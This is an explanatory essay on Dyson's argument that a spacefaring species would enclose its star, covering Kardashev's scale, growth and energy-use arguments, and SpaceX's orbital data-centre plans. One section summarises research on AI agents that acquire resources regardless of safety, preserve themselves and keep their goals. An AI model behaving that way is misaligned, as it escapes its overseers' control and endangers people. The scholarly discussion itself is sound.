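# Would a spacefaring species inevitably expand to use its star's energy? The Dyson sphere argument and its assumptions

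## Dyson's 1960 argument and what it takes for granted

A Dyson sphere is any collection of artificial objects around a star that captures a significant share of the star's light. The name comes from Freeman Dyson (1923–2020), a British-born physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who argued in 1960 that other civilizations may well have built such structures and that astronomers could find them by their heat. His proposal for a search rested on the claim that a technological species expands until it runs short of matter and energy, and that at ordinary rates of growth it would be using its star's entire output within a few thousand years.

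Dyson credited the idea of surrounding a star with artificial worlds to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), as Wright (2020), an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, notes in a review of the subject. In the novel, so many of these worlds surround the stars that the whole galaxy grows dim. Dyson added calculations and a way to search for such structures.

### Starlight in, heat out

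The Sun radiates about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) reports an estimate that humanity used about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts in 2018. The Sun's output is about 20 trillion times that, so one second of it would meet humanity's energy needs at the 2018 rate for more than 600,000 years. Earth receives roughly one part in two billion of this light, and nearly all the rest leaves the solar system unused.

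The energy a civilization uses ends up as heat. A motor warms its bearings, a computer warms its circuits, and a farm turns light into food that bodies then burn. In the vacuum of space, radiation is practically the only way to shed that heat, and an object that absorbs more energy than it radiates gets hotter until the two rates match. A sphere that absorbs 4 × 10²⁶ watts of sunlight must therefore radiate the same amount, but at longer wavelengths. The Sun's surface, at about 5,800 kelvin, shines mainly in visible light, while a sphere near room temperature (300 kelvin) would radiate its waste heat in the infrared, most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres.

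If a Dyson sphere powers a habitat or a computer, the star's entire output leaves as heat, so an astronomer can measure the energy supply from that heat without knowing how the energy was used. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *Detecting aliens through artificial sources of infra-red*, Dyson illustrated this with Earth at night, saying that an infrared telescope in orbit would pick out oil flares first and then the big cities. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, allows one exception, a sphere that sends part of its energy away in another form, such as radio waves from a beacon.

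### The argument step by step

Dyson's *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* added to a proposal from the year before. Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison had suggested listening for radio messages from nearby stars, which works only if someone there transmits. Dyson proposed also looking for waste heat, which would reveal a civilization even if it had no wish to communicate.

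Dyson argued that industry develops quickly compared with the life of a star, so any extraterrestrial beings that astronomers detect have very probably existed for millions of years and are far ahead of us. He then took it as a "reasonable working hypothesis" that they had spread to the limits set by "Malthusian principles", meaning that their population had grown until limited resources stopped it. The phrase refers to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who held that population grows until food runs short.

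To find that limit, Dyson used our solar system as a model and compared what humans were using in 1960 with what the system contains. The table gives those figures in modern units. Its last two columns are calculated from them using division and compound growth.

| | In use in 1960 | Available | Ratio | Time to get there at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter | 5 × 10¹⁶ kg (Earth's biosphere) | 2 × 10²⁷ kg (Jupiter) | 4 × 10¹⁰ | about 2,450 years |
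| Energy supply | 10¹³ W | 4 × 10²⁶ W (the Sun) | 4 × 10¹³ | about 3,150 years |

Dyson used three estimates to explain in what sense Jupiter is available to a civilization. The first concerns time. Dyson wrote that growth of 1% a year multiplies population and industry by 10¹² in about 3,000 years. The arithmetic is correct and even cautious, since 1.01³⁰⁰⁰ is about 9 × 10¹². Growth would have to continue for roughly another 150 years to match the Sun's full output.

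Dyson next estimated that taking apart and rearranging a planet of Jupiter's size would take about 10³⁷ joules, the energy the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at twice Earth's distance, would come to about 200 grams per square centimetre, forming a layer 2 to 3 metres thick, depending on density. Dyson judged this thick enough to live in, with room for the machinery to collect the sunlight falling on its inner side.

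The temperature follows from the balance between light absorbed and heat given off. If L is the star's output, R the radius of the sphere and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in units of watts, metres and kelvins), then

L = 4πR²σT⁴.

At twice Earth's distance from the Sun, T is about 278 kelvin, or 5 °C, which is within the range of 200 to 300 kelvin that Dyson gave. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* retells the argument with the shell at Earth's orbit, where the same formula gives about 394 kelvin, hotter than boiling water.

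Dyson found it "remarkable" that the time needed for growth, the mass of Jupiter, the output of the Sun and the thickness of a habitable layer should all fit together. If Jupiter had been a thousand times lighter, the shell would have been as thin as a coin. But this fit bears only on whether a species could build the shell, and Dyson gives one sentence to whether it would. He argues that Malthusian pressures will, "barring accidents", eventually drive an intelligent species to exploit its resources in some such way. He then immediately concludes that within a few thousand years of the start of industry, "any intelligent species should be found occupying an artificial biosphere" that completely surrounds its star.

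From outside, such a star would look like a dark object the size of Earth's orbit, as luminous as before but only in the infrared. Earth's atmosphere lets through infrared wavelengths from 8 to 12 micrometres, so telescopes in 1960 could already search for this radiation. Dyson also suggested checking visible stars for excess infrared, since a species might lack the matter to enclose its star completely. The share of starlight that collectors intercept, later called the covering fraction, could be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

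### Growth, and where it stops

Growth by a fixed percentage each year is exponential. An energy supply P₀ that grows at a yearly rate r becomes P₀ × (1 + r)ᵗ after t years, and it takes ln F / ln(1 + r) years to grow by a factor F. Dyson's factor of 4 × 10¹³ and a rate of 1% give the 3,150 years in the table. At 0.1% a year it takes about 31,000 years, and at 0.01% about 310,000, still far less than the millions of years that Dyson allowed. Assuming a lower rate therefore does little to weaken the argument. A stronger objection is that growth may stop before completing the 45 doublings that separate the energy supply of 1960 from the output of the Sun.

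The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev built the same assumption into a ranking of civilizations in 1964. He wanted to know which civilizations could broadcast a radio signal strong enough for us to pick up, so he sorted them by power. *What Kardashev Really Said* (Nielsen, 2014) gives his original definitions. Type I meant a technological level close to Earth's in 1964, at about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II meant a civilization that harnesses its star, at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, for example with a Dyson sphere. (The name apparently first appeared in print there, according to Wright's 2020 review; Dyson had written only of an "artificial biosphere".) Type III meant a civilization that commands power on the scale of a galaxy, at 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

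Later writers redefined Type I, which now usually means power on the scale of the sunlight that reaches a planet. This definition is more useful today. Types II and III still refer to the output of a star and of a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan spaced the types evenly, at 10¹⁶, 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts, and allowed decimals. On his version of the scale, humanity stood at about 0.73 in 2018, according to Centauri Dreams. The decimals can mislead because the scale is logarithmic, so a civilization at 0.73 uses about a five-hundredth of the power of one at 1.0.

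Kardashev, like Dyson, assumed growth of 1% a year, and worked out that a civilization like ours would reach Type II after 3,200 years and Type III after 5,800. Nobody could keep the second appointment. Light takes around 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so after 5,800 years a civilization could not have got to most of the stars whose power it was supposed to be using. Exponential growth always runs into some ceiling of this sort, and the usual description of a quantity that does so is logistic growth, which starts exponentially and then levels off:

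dP/dt = rP(1 − P/C),

where C is the ceiling. While P is small compared with C, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. At a thousandth of the ceiling, the energy supply still grows at 99.9% of the full rate. A civilization that looks back over its early history therefore cannot easily tell from the curve alone whether its ceiling lies a thousand times higher or a trillion times higher.

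In Dyson's argument, growth stops when a population reaches its Malthusian limit, so the history he sketched is roughly logistic, with the star's output as the ceiling, C. People who expect growth to end much sooner can accept the same equation with a smaller C. They disagree with Dyson about where the ceiling lies and whether resources set it.

### The six premises

Written out in full, the 1960 argument has six premises:

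1. Any technological beings that astronomers observe are probably very old.
2. Their population and industry grow until resources stop them.
3. More people or more industry means a larger energy supply.
4. When a species outgrows its planet, its next source of energy is its own star.
5. The matter, energy and time available are enough to surround the star.
6. All this holds for any intelligent species, and not just for one like ours.

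Dyson spends most of the paper on the fifth of these assumptions. His numbers are roughly right, but they show only that no law of physics or shortage of material rules out the construction.

Dyson also defends the premise about age, arguing in a single sentence that industrial development is quick and stars are long-lived, so a chance observation will rarely catch a species in its first few thousand years. This follows only if species stay technological for a long time. If a typical technological society lasted 10,000 years, the ones we could see would be thousands of years old, not millions. In a 1964 letter, reprinted in Scientific American's *50 Years Ago*, Dyson conceded that "we have no idea" whether a truly intelligent society would remain interested in advanced technology, or continue to need it, over millions of years. Dyson also wrote that the detectors people imagine would find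 technology, not intelligence.

The claim that a species would turn to its star next is only partly supported. The inventory of the solar system shows that no other source within reach delivers nearly as much power, but it leaves out the alternatives to capturing more of the star's power. A species might send its surplus people to other stars, fuse the hydrogen of its giant planets in reactors, or learn to do more with the same supply.

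The remaining three premises are assumptions. The paper introduces one of them, that growth continues until resources stop it, as a working hypothesis and a few paragraphs later treats it as an expectation. The calculations in between show that the limit is 4 × 10¹³ times present energy use, but they give no further reason to believe that a species would keep growing until it reached that limit.

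Dyson did not explicitly state how growth relates to energy use. He compared an expansion of "population and industry" by a factor of 10¹² with the Sun's output, as though each new person or factory needed as much power as the last one. That may be a fair first guess about economies, but a population can in principle grow while energy use per head falls.

The paper uses one solar system as its model and one species as its evidence. Extending its conclusion to "any intelligent species" assumes that growth works the same way in beings of whom, as Dyson said, we have no direct knowledge. The claim that spacefaring species inevitably expand to use their star's energy depends on both this premise and the one about growth. Every such species would have to keep growing for hundreds of generations.

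### Other species, and ours

Before presenting any figures, Dyson wrote, "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system". He meant the argument to describe only what may have happened elsewhere. A few paragraphs later, however, he claimed that growth should lead any intelligent species to enclose its star. Humans are an intelligent species, so the claim implies that, barring accidents, we will do so too, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement. If our future is open, as that statement suggests, some intelligent species may never enclose their stars, and the claim about all of them is too strong.

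One could read the stronger sentence as loose phrasing in a very short paper. Dyson hedged it with "reasonable expectation", and to justify a telescope search he needed only the possibility that some species had enclosed their stars. His later wording fits that reading. In the 1998 interview with Web of Stories, he said the beings who should be detectable are those "who are expansionist or have not controlled their populations", which leaves room for species that aren't expansionist and have controlled their populations. Still, people usually repeat the unconditional version, and only that version implies a prediction about humanity.

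### The letters of July 1960

*Science* printed three letters about the paper the following month, together with Dyson's reply. *No Dyson Spheres Found Yet* (Sean, 2010) reproduces all four.

John Maddox, writing from the *Washington Post*, argued that no planet contains enough structural steel to keep a revolving shell rigid, and that the shell's material would slide towards the equator. He argued that a ring would also fail, breaking up into lumps and ending as one or more planets. Dyson agreed that a solid shell or ring was "mechanically impossible", and explained that the biosphere in the paper was a loose swarm of objects, each on its own orbit around the star. Wright's 2020 review gives another reason a solid sphere would fail. The star's gravity exerts no net force on a uniform shell around it, so nothing holds the shell in place, and after any small push it would drift until it struck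 the star.

In Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, Dyson later blamed science fiction writers for the rigid shell and said he did not altogether approve of the name. The writers' reading was partly understandable, because the 1960 paper does describe a "spherical shell" of a definite thickness. Dyson's argument does not depend on a rigid shell, since a swarm of separate objects that absorbs all the star's light gives off just as much heat.

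The science fiction writer Poul Anderson made the more damaging objection. He pointed out that at the 1960 growth rate, Earth would have one person on every square foot of land in less than 800 years. A population growing that fast would use up the surplus it needed to build a Dyson sphere long before construction was well under way, while a population that limited its numbers would have no use for one. He added that no government could keep its people working on such a project for thousands of years without a revolt.

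Dyson's own figures support part of this complaint. If a species' energy use grows at 1% a year until it equals the Sun's output, its total use up to that date is about 100 years of that output. Dismantling Jupiter takes 800 years' worth, so the species would have used, for all purposes, only an eighth of the energy the job requires. It could make up the difference with another 700 years at full output, and collectors much thinner than a habitable shell would need far less material than Jupiter contains. But people could not live in the finished shell as early as the paper implies.

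Dyson's reply, in the text that Sean gives, did not address the economic surplus but disputed the idea of a single project. Dyson thought an open society would spread by multiplying "city-states", each on an independent orbit, and that the swarm would build up without anybody planning it. Wright's 2023 paper compares this to a forest whose canopy slowly closes and shades the ground. This answers the objection about a revolt, because each habitat only has to be worth building for the people who move in, and nobody has to work on a project that distant descendants will finish.

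It does not resolve the other half of Anderson's dilemma, in which a population limits itself and doesn't need a swarm. Dyson wrote that whether a species levels off near the Malthusian limit or far below it was "a question of taste", but believed that only a rigid "police state" would be likely to settle far below. This leaves out a free society whose members choose to have small families. Dyson also called the argument "admittedly anthropomorphic" and granted that terms like "police state" and "open society" probably mean nothing outside our own species. Dyson was thus defending the argument's central premise as a personal belief about human politics, less than two months after extending it to every intelligent species.

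The third correspondent, Eugene Sloane, asked why beings so far ahead of us would not have detected us already, but Dyson did not address the question.

### The 1966 version

Six years after the first paper, Dyson returned to the subject in an essay, "The Search for Extraterrestrial Technology", for a volume in honour of the physicist Hans Bethe. Much of the essay is about engineering. According to Wright's 2020 review, Dyson calculated that rigid structures in space could be up to a million kilometres across and still be very light, and that planets could in principle supply enough material for a sphere metres thick. One way to get the material was to turn a planet into the rotor of an electric motor and spin it ever faster until its equator flew off. Dyson told Web of Stories that he was not recommending this, only showing that physics allows it.

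In the passages that Wright's 2023 paper quotes, Dyson no longer relies on population pressure. He proposes to think about the biggest artificial activities that physics and engineering permit, and declines to discuss why anyone would undertake them. He points out that humans explode hydrogen bombs and send rockets to the Moon, and that it is hard to say exactly why. His rule is that however big or "crazy" a project may be, one technological society in a million might feel driven to carry it out, so long as physics allows it.

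This claim is far easier to defend than the one from 1960. Of the six premises, it depends on the fifth, that the work is feasible, and part of the first, since a society must last long enough to carry the work out. It does not require growth to continue until resources stop it, or all species to behave alike. Even many examples of societies that levelled off early would not count against it.

The 1966 rule rests on a weaker premise than the 1960 argument, but it requires a large number of societies. If each society independently has a one-in-a-million chance of enclosing its star, the chance that at least one does so is about 63% among a million societies and about 0.1% among a thousand. The weaker premise also supports a weaker conclusion about any particular species. If the premises of the 1960 argument hold, humans will enclose their star unless some accident prevents it, whereas the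 1966 rule allows humans and nearly every other society to leave their stars alone for as long as they shine.

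## The case that expansion reaches the star: growth, and uses for energy

In 1960 Dyson expected Malthusian pressures to drive a species to enclose its star, but in 1966 he declined to discuss motives. Later writers have made two arguments for the same outcome. The first is that living things multiply until something checks them, and a spacefaring species can remove every check except a shortage of energy. A falling birth rate would weaken this argument but not the second, which is that energy helps with almost any aim, so even a population that had stopped growing would have uses for more of it.

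### Growth until only energy is short

In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) use an argument from reproduction to justify searching for waste heat from other galaxies. They begin with unintelligent life. Mould spreads to the edge of its dish, and a forest thickens until no sunlight reaches the floor. Because organisms reproduce, their numbers can grow exponentially until something in their surroundings stops them.

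To apply this to beings whose bodies and habits nobody knows, Wright and colleagues propose a "physicist's definition". They define life as "matter that processes resources and energy to produce more of itself", and intelligent life as life that can use energy to overcome a local shortage. A barnacle on a whale can eat only what drifts past, while the whale uses energy to hunt. Octopuses unscrew jars to reach food, and humans remove salt from seawater. They admit that their definition of life is broad enough to include growing crystals, and that their definition of intelligence might cover an ant colony or a grove of trees spreading over a hillside. They treat intelligence as a matter of degree, with humans far more intelligent than whales and whales far more intelligent than trees.

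Wright and colleagues conclude that a spacefaring species faces "no practical resource limitation that it cannot overcome, except that of energy". With enough power, for example, a farmer without rain can desalinate seawater, and one without soil can grow crops in a nutrient solution. On this account, a spacefaring species that keeps multiplying ends up using all the energy within reach. Wright and colleagues call such a species free-energy-limited.

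Free energy is the part of an energy supply that can do work, and its share of the supply depends on temperature. If machinery runs on sunlight at 5,800 kelvin and sheds its heat at 300 kelvin, at most 1 − 300/5,800, or about 95%, of the energy can do work. A free-energy-limited species could get more done by wasting less, and it could look for more energy at other stars. At its own star, nearly all the energy it used would leave as waste heat. Wright and colleagues think that perhaps no species reaches this limit, but that one using more than a few percent of the available energy would detectably change the infrared brightness of its planet, star or galaxy.

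Wright and colleagues use Earth's biosphere as an example of how far growth goes without intelligence. After 4 billion years, life covers most of the planet's surface, yet by their estimate it captures only around 5% of the solar energy for its metabolism. That estimate is too high if it refers to the energy that plants and algae store in chemical form, which biologists usually put at about 130 terawatts, less than 0.1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Wright and colleagues attribute the low share to the uneven supply of fresh water, phosphorus and nitrogen. In most places, organisms run out of one of these before they run out of light. Irrigation and artificial fertilizer supply them, and have made plant life common in parts of the American Southwest and the Middle East where little grew before. Wright and colleagues see wind farms and solar panels as further steps in the same direction.

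The comparison supports the claim that intelligent beings can push back limits that held for billions of years. It also shows that life, through reproduction alone, used far less energy than was available on one planet. The argument therefore depends on what intelligent beings choose to do with their abilities.

### Whether the definition contains the conclusion

The argument is partly circular, because it defines intelligence as the ability to overcome shortages and then concludes that intelligent species will overcome every shortage but one. But the definition only describes an ability, which a species may have without using. A species whose members have just enough children to replace themselves still turns energy into new members, and it could still overcome a shortage if it had to. It can meet the definitions of both life and intelligence for a million years without increasing its energy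 supply. Wright and colleagues accordingly write that living species are "in principle, capable of exponential growth".

On this reading, the definition does not assume that expansion is inevitable, but it does not establish it either. It describes a species that can grow until energy runs out. To conclude that the species will do so, we must also assume that its members will keep wanting more. Wright and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that only energy and "our will to apply it" limit the human food supply, but that will is not part of their definition.

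A stricter reading would close the gap by counting a species as intelligent only while it actually removed each check on its growth. Every intelligent species that survived long enough would then become free-energy-limited, but only because "intelligent" had been redefined to exclude species that limit their own growth, even a society of astronomers that kept its numbers steady.

Wright and colleagues anticipate this complaint. They reply that they do not intend to "define away" beings without much waste heat as unintelligent, and that their definitions only describe the kinds of beings a waste-heat search could find. They also say they deliberately play down the biological limits on Earth's species because they want to know the largest energy supply that physics permits. This is a reasonable way to plan a search, but it does not show what share of spacefaring species would produce enough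 waste heat to be found. With this reply, they therefore give up any claim that expansion is inevitable.

Wright and colleagues argue from human history that people will go on wanting more energy. Rising demand has led people to exploit sources that are increasingly hard to tap, and if one country stops increasing its supply, humanity as a whole may still continue. They accept that world population may level off for social reasons, but don't think this necessarily applies to a species that later expands into space. They are right that a pause of a century or two would not prove that growth had stopped permanently, though it would not show that growth must resume either. They add that a halt explains why we see no signs of other civilizations only if every culture of every species chooses it, an assumption they call the monocultural fallacy.

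The growth argument also requires a species to turn to its star rather than another energy source. Wright and colleagues expect long-lived civilizations with large energy supplies to run mainly on starlight, which in their view contains most of the useful free energy in a planetary system. The other sources are smaller but still enormous. Fusing all of Jupiter's hydrogen into helium would release about 8 × 10⁴¹ joules, as much as the Sun radiates in some 65 million years. A civilization using a thousand times as much power as humanity did in 2018 could run on that for more than a billion billion years, if it could build reactors that burn ordinary hydrogen. A shortage of energy would therefore force a species to enclose its star only if its demand were already close to the star's output. A species with smaller needs might still collect starlight because that is easier than building fusion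 reactors.

Wright and colleagues do not expect overcrowding to be the reason a species settles other stars. They argue that ships could never carry enough people to relieve a crowded planet, and that Europeans settled the Americas for various social and political reasons once they could cross the ocean. They calculate that settlers could fill a galaxy even if each colony stopped growing once it matured. This makes widespread settlement more plausible, but it weakens the link with Dyson spheres, because colonies that had stopped growing could occupy every star in a galaxy and leave nearly all the starlight unused. The inhabitants would want a star's whole output only if they had a purpose that took that much energy.

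### Computers that run on a star

Ordinary comfort does not require a star's entire output. If ten billion people shared the Sun's output equally, each would have about 4 × 10¹⁶ watts, some 2,000 times what all of humanity used in 2018.

Computing could use a star's entire output. In 1997 Robert Bradbury (1956–2011) proposed "Matrioshka brains", machines that would use all of that energy to perform as many computations as possible. He named them after Russian nesting dolls because he imagined several shells around the star, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. In a 2023 paper, Wright found little or no advantage in the nesting, but the builders of a single layer of computers would have the same reason to collect starlight.

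Computing requires a minimum amount of energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 that a computer at temperature T must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit of information it erases, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). At 300 kelvin that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer using the Sun's whole output could erase up to about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. A colder computer needs less energy per bit, and a program that erases fewer bits gets more done with the same energy. For any given design, though, doubling the energy supply allows twice the computation.

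It is harder to say what anyone would do with a computer of that size. Writers have suggested simulated worlds, or minds copied from human brains into software. These uses matter to the argument because they have no natural end. A society that valued running such minds could always run more of them. If the minds count as people, however, running more of them is another form of population growth, and it depends on the same premise that the inhabitants will keep wanting more.

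### Energy as a means to almost any end

The general version of this argument comes from the study of artificial intelligence. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines built to pursue very different goals would tend to share some behaviors, including acquiring resources. Every computation and physical action takes space, time, matter and free energy, so a machine can nearly always pursue its goal better with more of them. Omohundro's example was a robot designed only to play chess well. More computing power would help it win, so he argued that it would try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety unless its designers took special care to prevent this.

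The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea as "instrumental convergence" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that agents with a wide range of final goals, which they want for their own sake, would share several instrumental goals, which they want as a means. These include staying in existence and acquiring resources. He thought even a superintelligent machine with no rivals would have reason to acquire more than a modest amount. It would lack the desire for status that drives much of people's pursuit of wealth, but mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything it might want. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere to defend that region or to compute better ways of arranging it.

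Bostrom and Omohundro were writing about individual machines, and a society is not a single agent with one goal. Their reasoning still partly applies to a society, because more energy, like more money, can be useful to each of its members even if they disagree about nearly everything.

J. Dmitri Gallow, also a philosopher, tested the claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that such an agent leans towards choices that leave it more options later and towards keeping its current desires, but has no separate bias towards acquiring resources. More energy often brings more options, so the result gives Omohundro and Bostrom some support, but it is far from showing a near-universal drive to collect energy.

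### When collecting stops being worthwhile

An agent can value energy and still reach a point where it has enough. Let V(E) be the value it places on an energy supply E, and let c be the value it gives up to add one more watt. Another watt is worth collecting as long as V′(E), the extra value it brings, is greater than c. The table applies this rule to three kinds of goal, where the parameter *a* is how much the agent cares about energy and c is fixed.

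| Kind of goal | Value of a supply E | Where collecting stops |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, such as as many computations as possible | aE | At the star's whole output if a is greater than c; otherwise it never starts |
| Diminishing returns, where each doubling is worth the same | a ln E | At E = a/c |
| Satiable, such as a fixed task | Rises until the task is done, then stays flat | When the task is done, or earlier |

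Diminishing returns give a species a reason to stop early, but how early depends on the cost of energy. Under the formula in the table, going from half the Sun's output to all of it is worth no more than doubling the energy supply of 2018, yet it takes about ten trillion times as many new collectors. If the cost of a watt falls to a thousandth of what it was, the species goes on to collect a thousand times as much. Bostrom's case relies on falling costs. He argued that once someone can build a machine that copies itself from local material, the sender pays only for the first successful one. For a species with diminishing returns that was content with humanity's 2018 supply, the cost of a watt would have to fall by a factor of about 20 trillion before it enclosed a star like the Sun. Self-copying machines might make that possible.

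Goals that an agent can satisfy are a more serious problem for the argument, since making energy easier to obtain gives the agent no reason to continue once the task is done. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a machine with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips would still keep using resources after making them, because it could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly. This holds for an agent that values any increase in certainty, however small, and has no other goals. An agent stops checking if it accepts a 0.1% chance of a miscount, or if checking would interfere with another of its goals.

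The cost of energy also includes the risks of gathering it. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, expects that an AI planning a civilization's expansion would treat uncontrolled self-replicating machines as a major danger, and would allow only slow copying that it could inspect and stop. Ivliev nevertheless regards expansion as rational for any civilization whose machines can sustain and extend an industry in space. Probes and outposts around other stars would spread risk, gather knowledge and preserve living things. (Ivliev disagrees here with the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that civilizations which leave major decisions to AI might lose interest in large-scale expansion, if its main motives are prestige and romance.)

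The expansion that Ivliev describes takes very little energy. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much sunlight as falls on one square kilometre near Earth's orbit in nine hours. Ivliev supposes one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to visit each of some 10,000 planetary systems within 100 light-years. The probes' kinetic energy averages 1.4 megawatts over that time, less than a ten-millionth of the power humanity used in 2018. Even if launching wasted 99.9% of the energy supplied, the programme would need no more than the output of one large power station.

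An agent could therefore seek resources, protect itself against disaster and spread to thousands of stars without collecting a noticeable fraction of any star's light. The argument from usefulness leads to a Dyson sphere mainly for agents with open-ended uses for energy, such as computing. Agents that get diminishing returns from more energy would have reason to build one only if collectors took extraordinarily little effort and material to build.

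### A million data centres in orbit

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, cited Kardashev's scale when it asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to a million solar-powered satellites as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can harness the Sun's full power. In the version printed in isstracker.pl's *SpaceX files plans for million-satellite orbital data center constellation*, that sentence ends with a promise to secure humanity's "multiplanetary future among the stars". According to Fortune (2026), the application also gave a more immediate reason, the "explosive growth of data demands driven by AI".

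SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which answers objections from competitors and astronomers, points to rising demand for AI computing, plentiful sunlight in orbit and the ease of shedding heat into space. It also argues that orbital data centres would disturb less land and reduce the environmental harm from expanding electricity grids. None of these reasons depends on population growth, so the plan fits the argument from usefulness much better than the argument from reproduction.

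The FCC approved the network, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026 and gave SpaceX longer than usual to build it (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). FCC rules normally give a company six years to launch half of a satellite system and nine years to complete it. SpaceX asked for an exemption from both deadlines in its *Waiver Requests*, but the FCC extended them instead. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, half of the total by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040.

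It is still uncertain whether the system will work and how much it will cost. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists technical feasibility among the open questions. In *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition*, the consultancy Forrester questioned the timing of the application, which arrived alongside other company news. The reference to Kardashev may be partly salesmanship, and it is weak evidence of what the company will do.

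SpaceX's plan does show that some people with money to invest see a use for sunlight in space that has nothing to do with overcrowding. Smith reports that the Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space, lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centres. The episode also shows that one group's objections may have little effect. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval, but the FCC held that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. Still, all nine companies are run by humans in the same decade, and five of them need permission from the same US agency. We cannot infer from their plans how other species behave, or how humans will behave over the next few thousand years.

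The plan's scale limits what anyone can infer from it. SpaceX's first design, as Ivliev describes it, would supply about 120 kilowatts for computing. A million such satellites would use 1.2 × 10¹¹ watts, about 0.6% of humanity's energy use in 2018 and three parts in 10¹⁶ of the Sun's output. At 20% efficiency, they would still need about 440 square kilometres of solar panels, far more than the very roughly 0.1 square kilometres that Wright estimated were in Earth orbit in 2023. If the project makes a profit, it will show that another watt is worth more than it costs at a supply of 10¹¹ watts, but the same might not be true at 10²⁶ watts.

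The network also could not reach that level from its orbits, which lie no more than 2,000 kilometres above the ground. Satellites that caught all the sunlight passing through that region would collect less than a billionth of the Sun's output and leave Earth in the dark. In the longer term, SpaceX and its partners hope to make solar panels on the Moon and use an electromagnetic launcher to send computing satellites into deep space. Ivliev puts this ambition at 500 to 1,000 terawatts of new satellites a year. If every satellite lasted forever, adding 1,000 terawatts a year would match the Sun's output after about 400 billion years, long after the Sun has died. If the yearly rate grew by 1% a year, it would take about 2,200 years.

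## The case that growth levels off first

Dyson in 1960, and later Wright and colleagues, argued that a spacefaring species can keep growing until energy is the only resource in short supply. Their critics also expect growth to follow something like a logistic curve, but with a limit billions of times lower if it depends on what a planet can bear, and trillions of times lower if it depends on what the inhabitants need. A civilization that levelled off at either limit might last for millions of years and leave almost all of its star's light unused.

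### Fast growers and lasting ones

The best-known version of this view comes from the debate over the Fermi paradox. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no other civilizations, given how long the galaxy has had to produce them. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart called the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth today "Fact A." He argued that any species able to travel between stars would have settled the whole galaxy long ago, and concluded that we are the only civilization in it.

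Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, replied that Hart had assumed exponential growth. They proposed that no intelligent civilization may be able to sustain it. A fast-growing civilization would then either collapse or slow down, and a slow-growing one might not have reached us yet. On this account, Fact A is evidence against civilizations that grow fast and survive, but not against slow-growing ones or the remnants of collapsed ones.

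Their evidence comes from human history. Earth has a fixed mass and receives sunlight at a steady rate, so people cannot keep using more of its resources every year. Haqq-Misra and Baum cite Easter Island as a society that probably shrank because it had used up its resources. But Moreno-Mayar and colleagues, who published an analysis of ancient genomes from the island in 2024, found no sign of a population crash before Europeans arrived. A better example is the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, an intelligent people whose numbers have not grown exponentially. Haqq-Misra and Baum also point out that world population growth is slowing.

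Nobody in this debate thinks exponential growth can go on forever. Dyson's own history ends with a population that has stopped growing because it ran out of sunlight. The sustainability solution counts against a Dyson sphere only if growth stops well below the star's output, and Haqq-Misra and Baum leave that open. They allow that a civilization might safely grow exponentially until it had colonized its solar system, in which case the civilizations that lasted would level off where Dyson expected.

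*The Grass of the Universe* (2024) draws a stricter conclusion from the same proposal. It argues that any surviving civilization will tend to keep its economy steady or let it shrink, and will be "too busy saving its planetary environment" to do anything we could notice. But a civilization could also protect its planet by moving heavy industry into orbit, where far more sunlight is available.

### The light cage

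In 2002 the engineer Colin McInnes calculated how far a civilization could spread before the speed of light put an end to exponential growth. Suppose it occupies a sphere of radius r and its frontier moves outward at speed v. The volume is V = (4/3)πr³, and it increases by 4πr²v a year. Dividing the increase by the volume gives the growth rate:

(dV/dt)/V = 3v/r.

As a civilization's sphere of territory gets bigger, the percentage by which it can grow each year falls. If the frontier moves at the speed of light, territory can grow by 3% a year at a radius of 100 light-years, but only by 1% at 300 light-years. Beyond 300 light-years, even ships travelling at light speed could not meet a demand for territory that grew by 1% a year. McInnes called this boundary the light cage. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, reports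 that McInnes expected a civilization to reach it after about 8,000 years, the time a sphere the size of Earth would take to grow to that radius if its volume increased by 1% a year.

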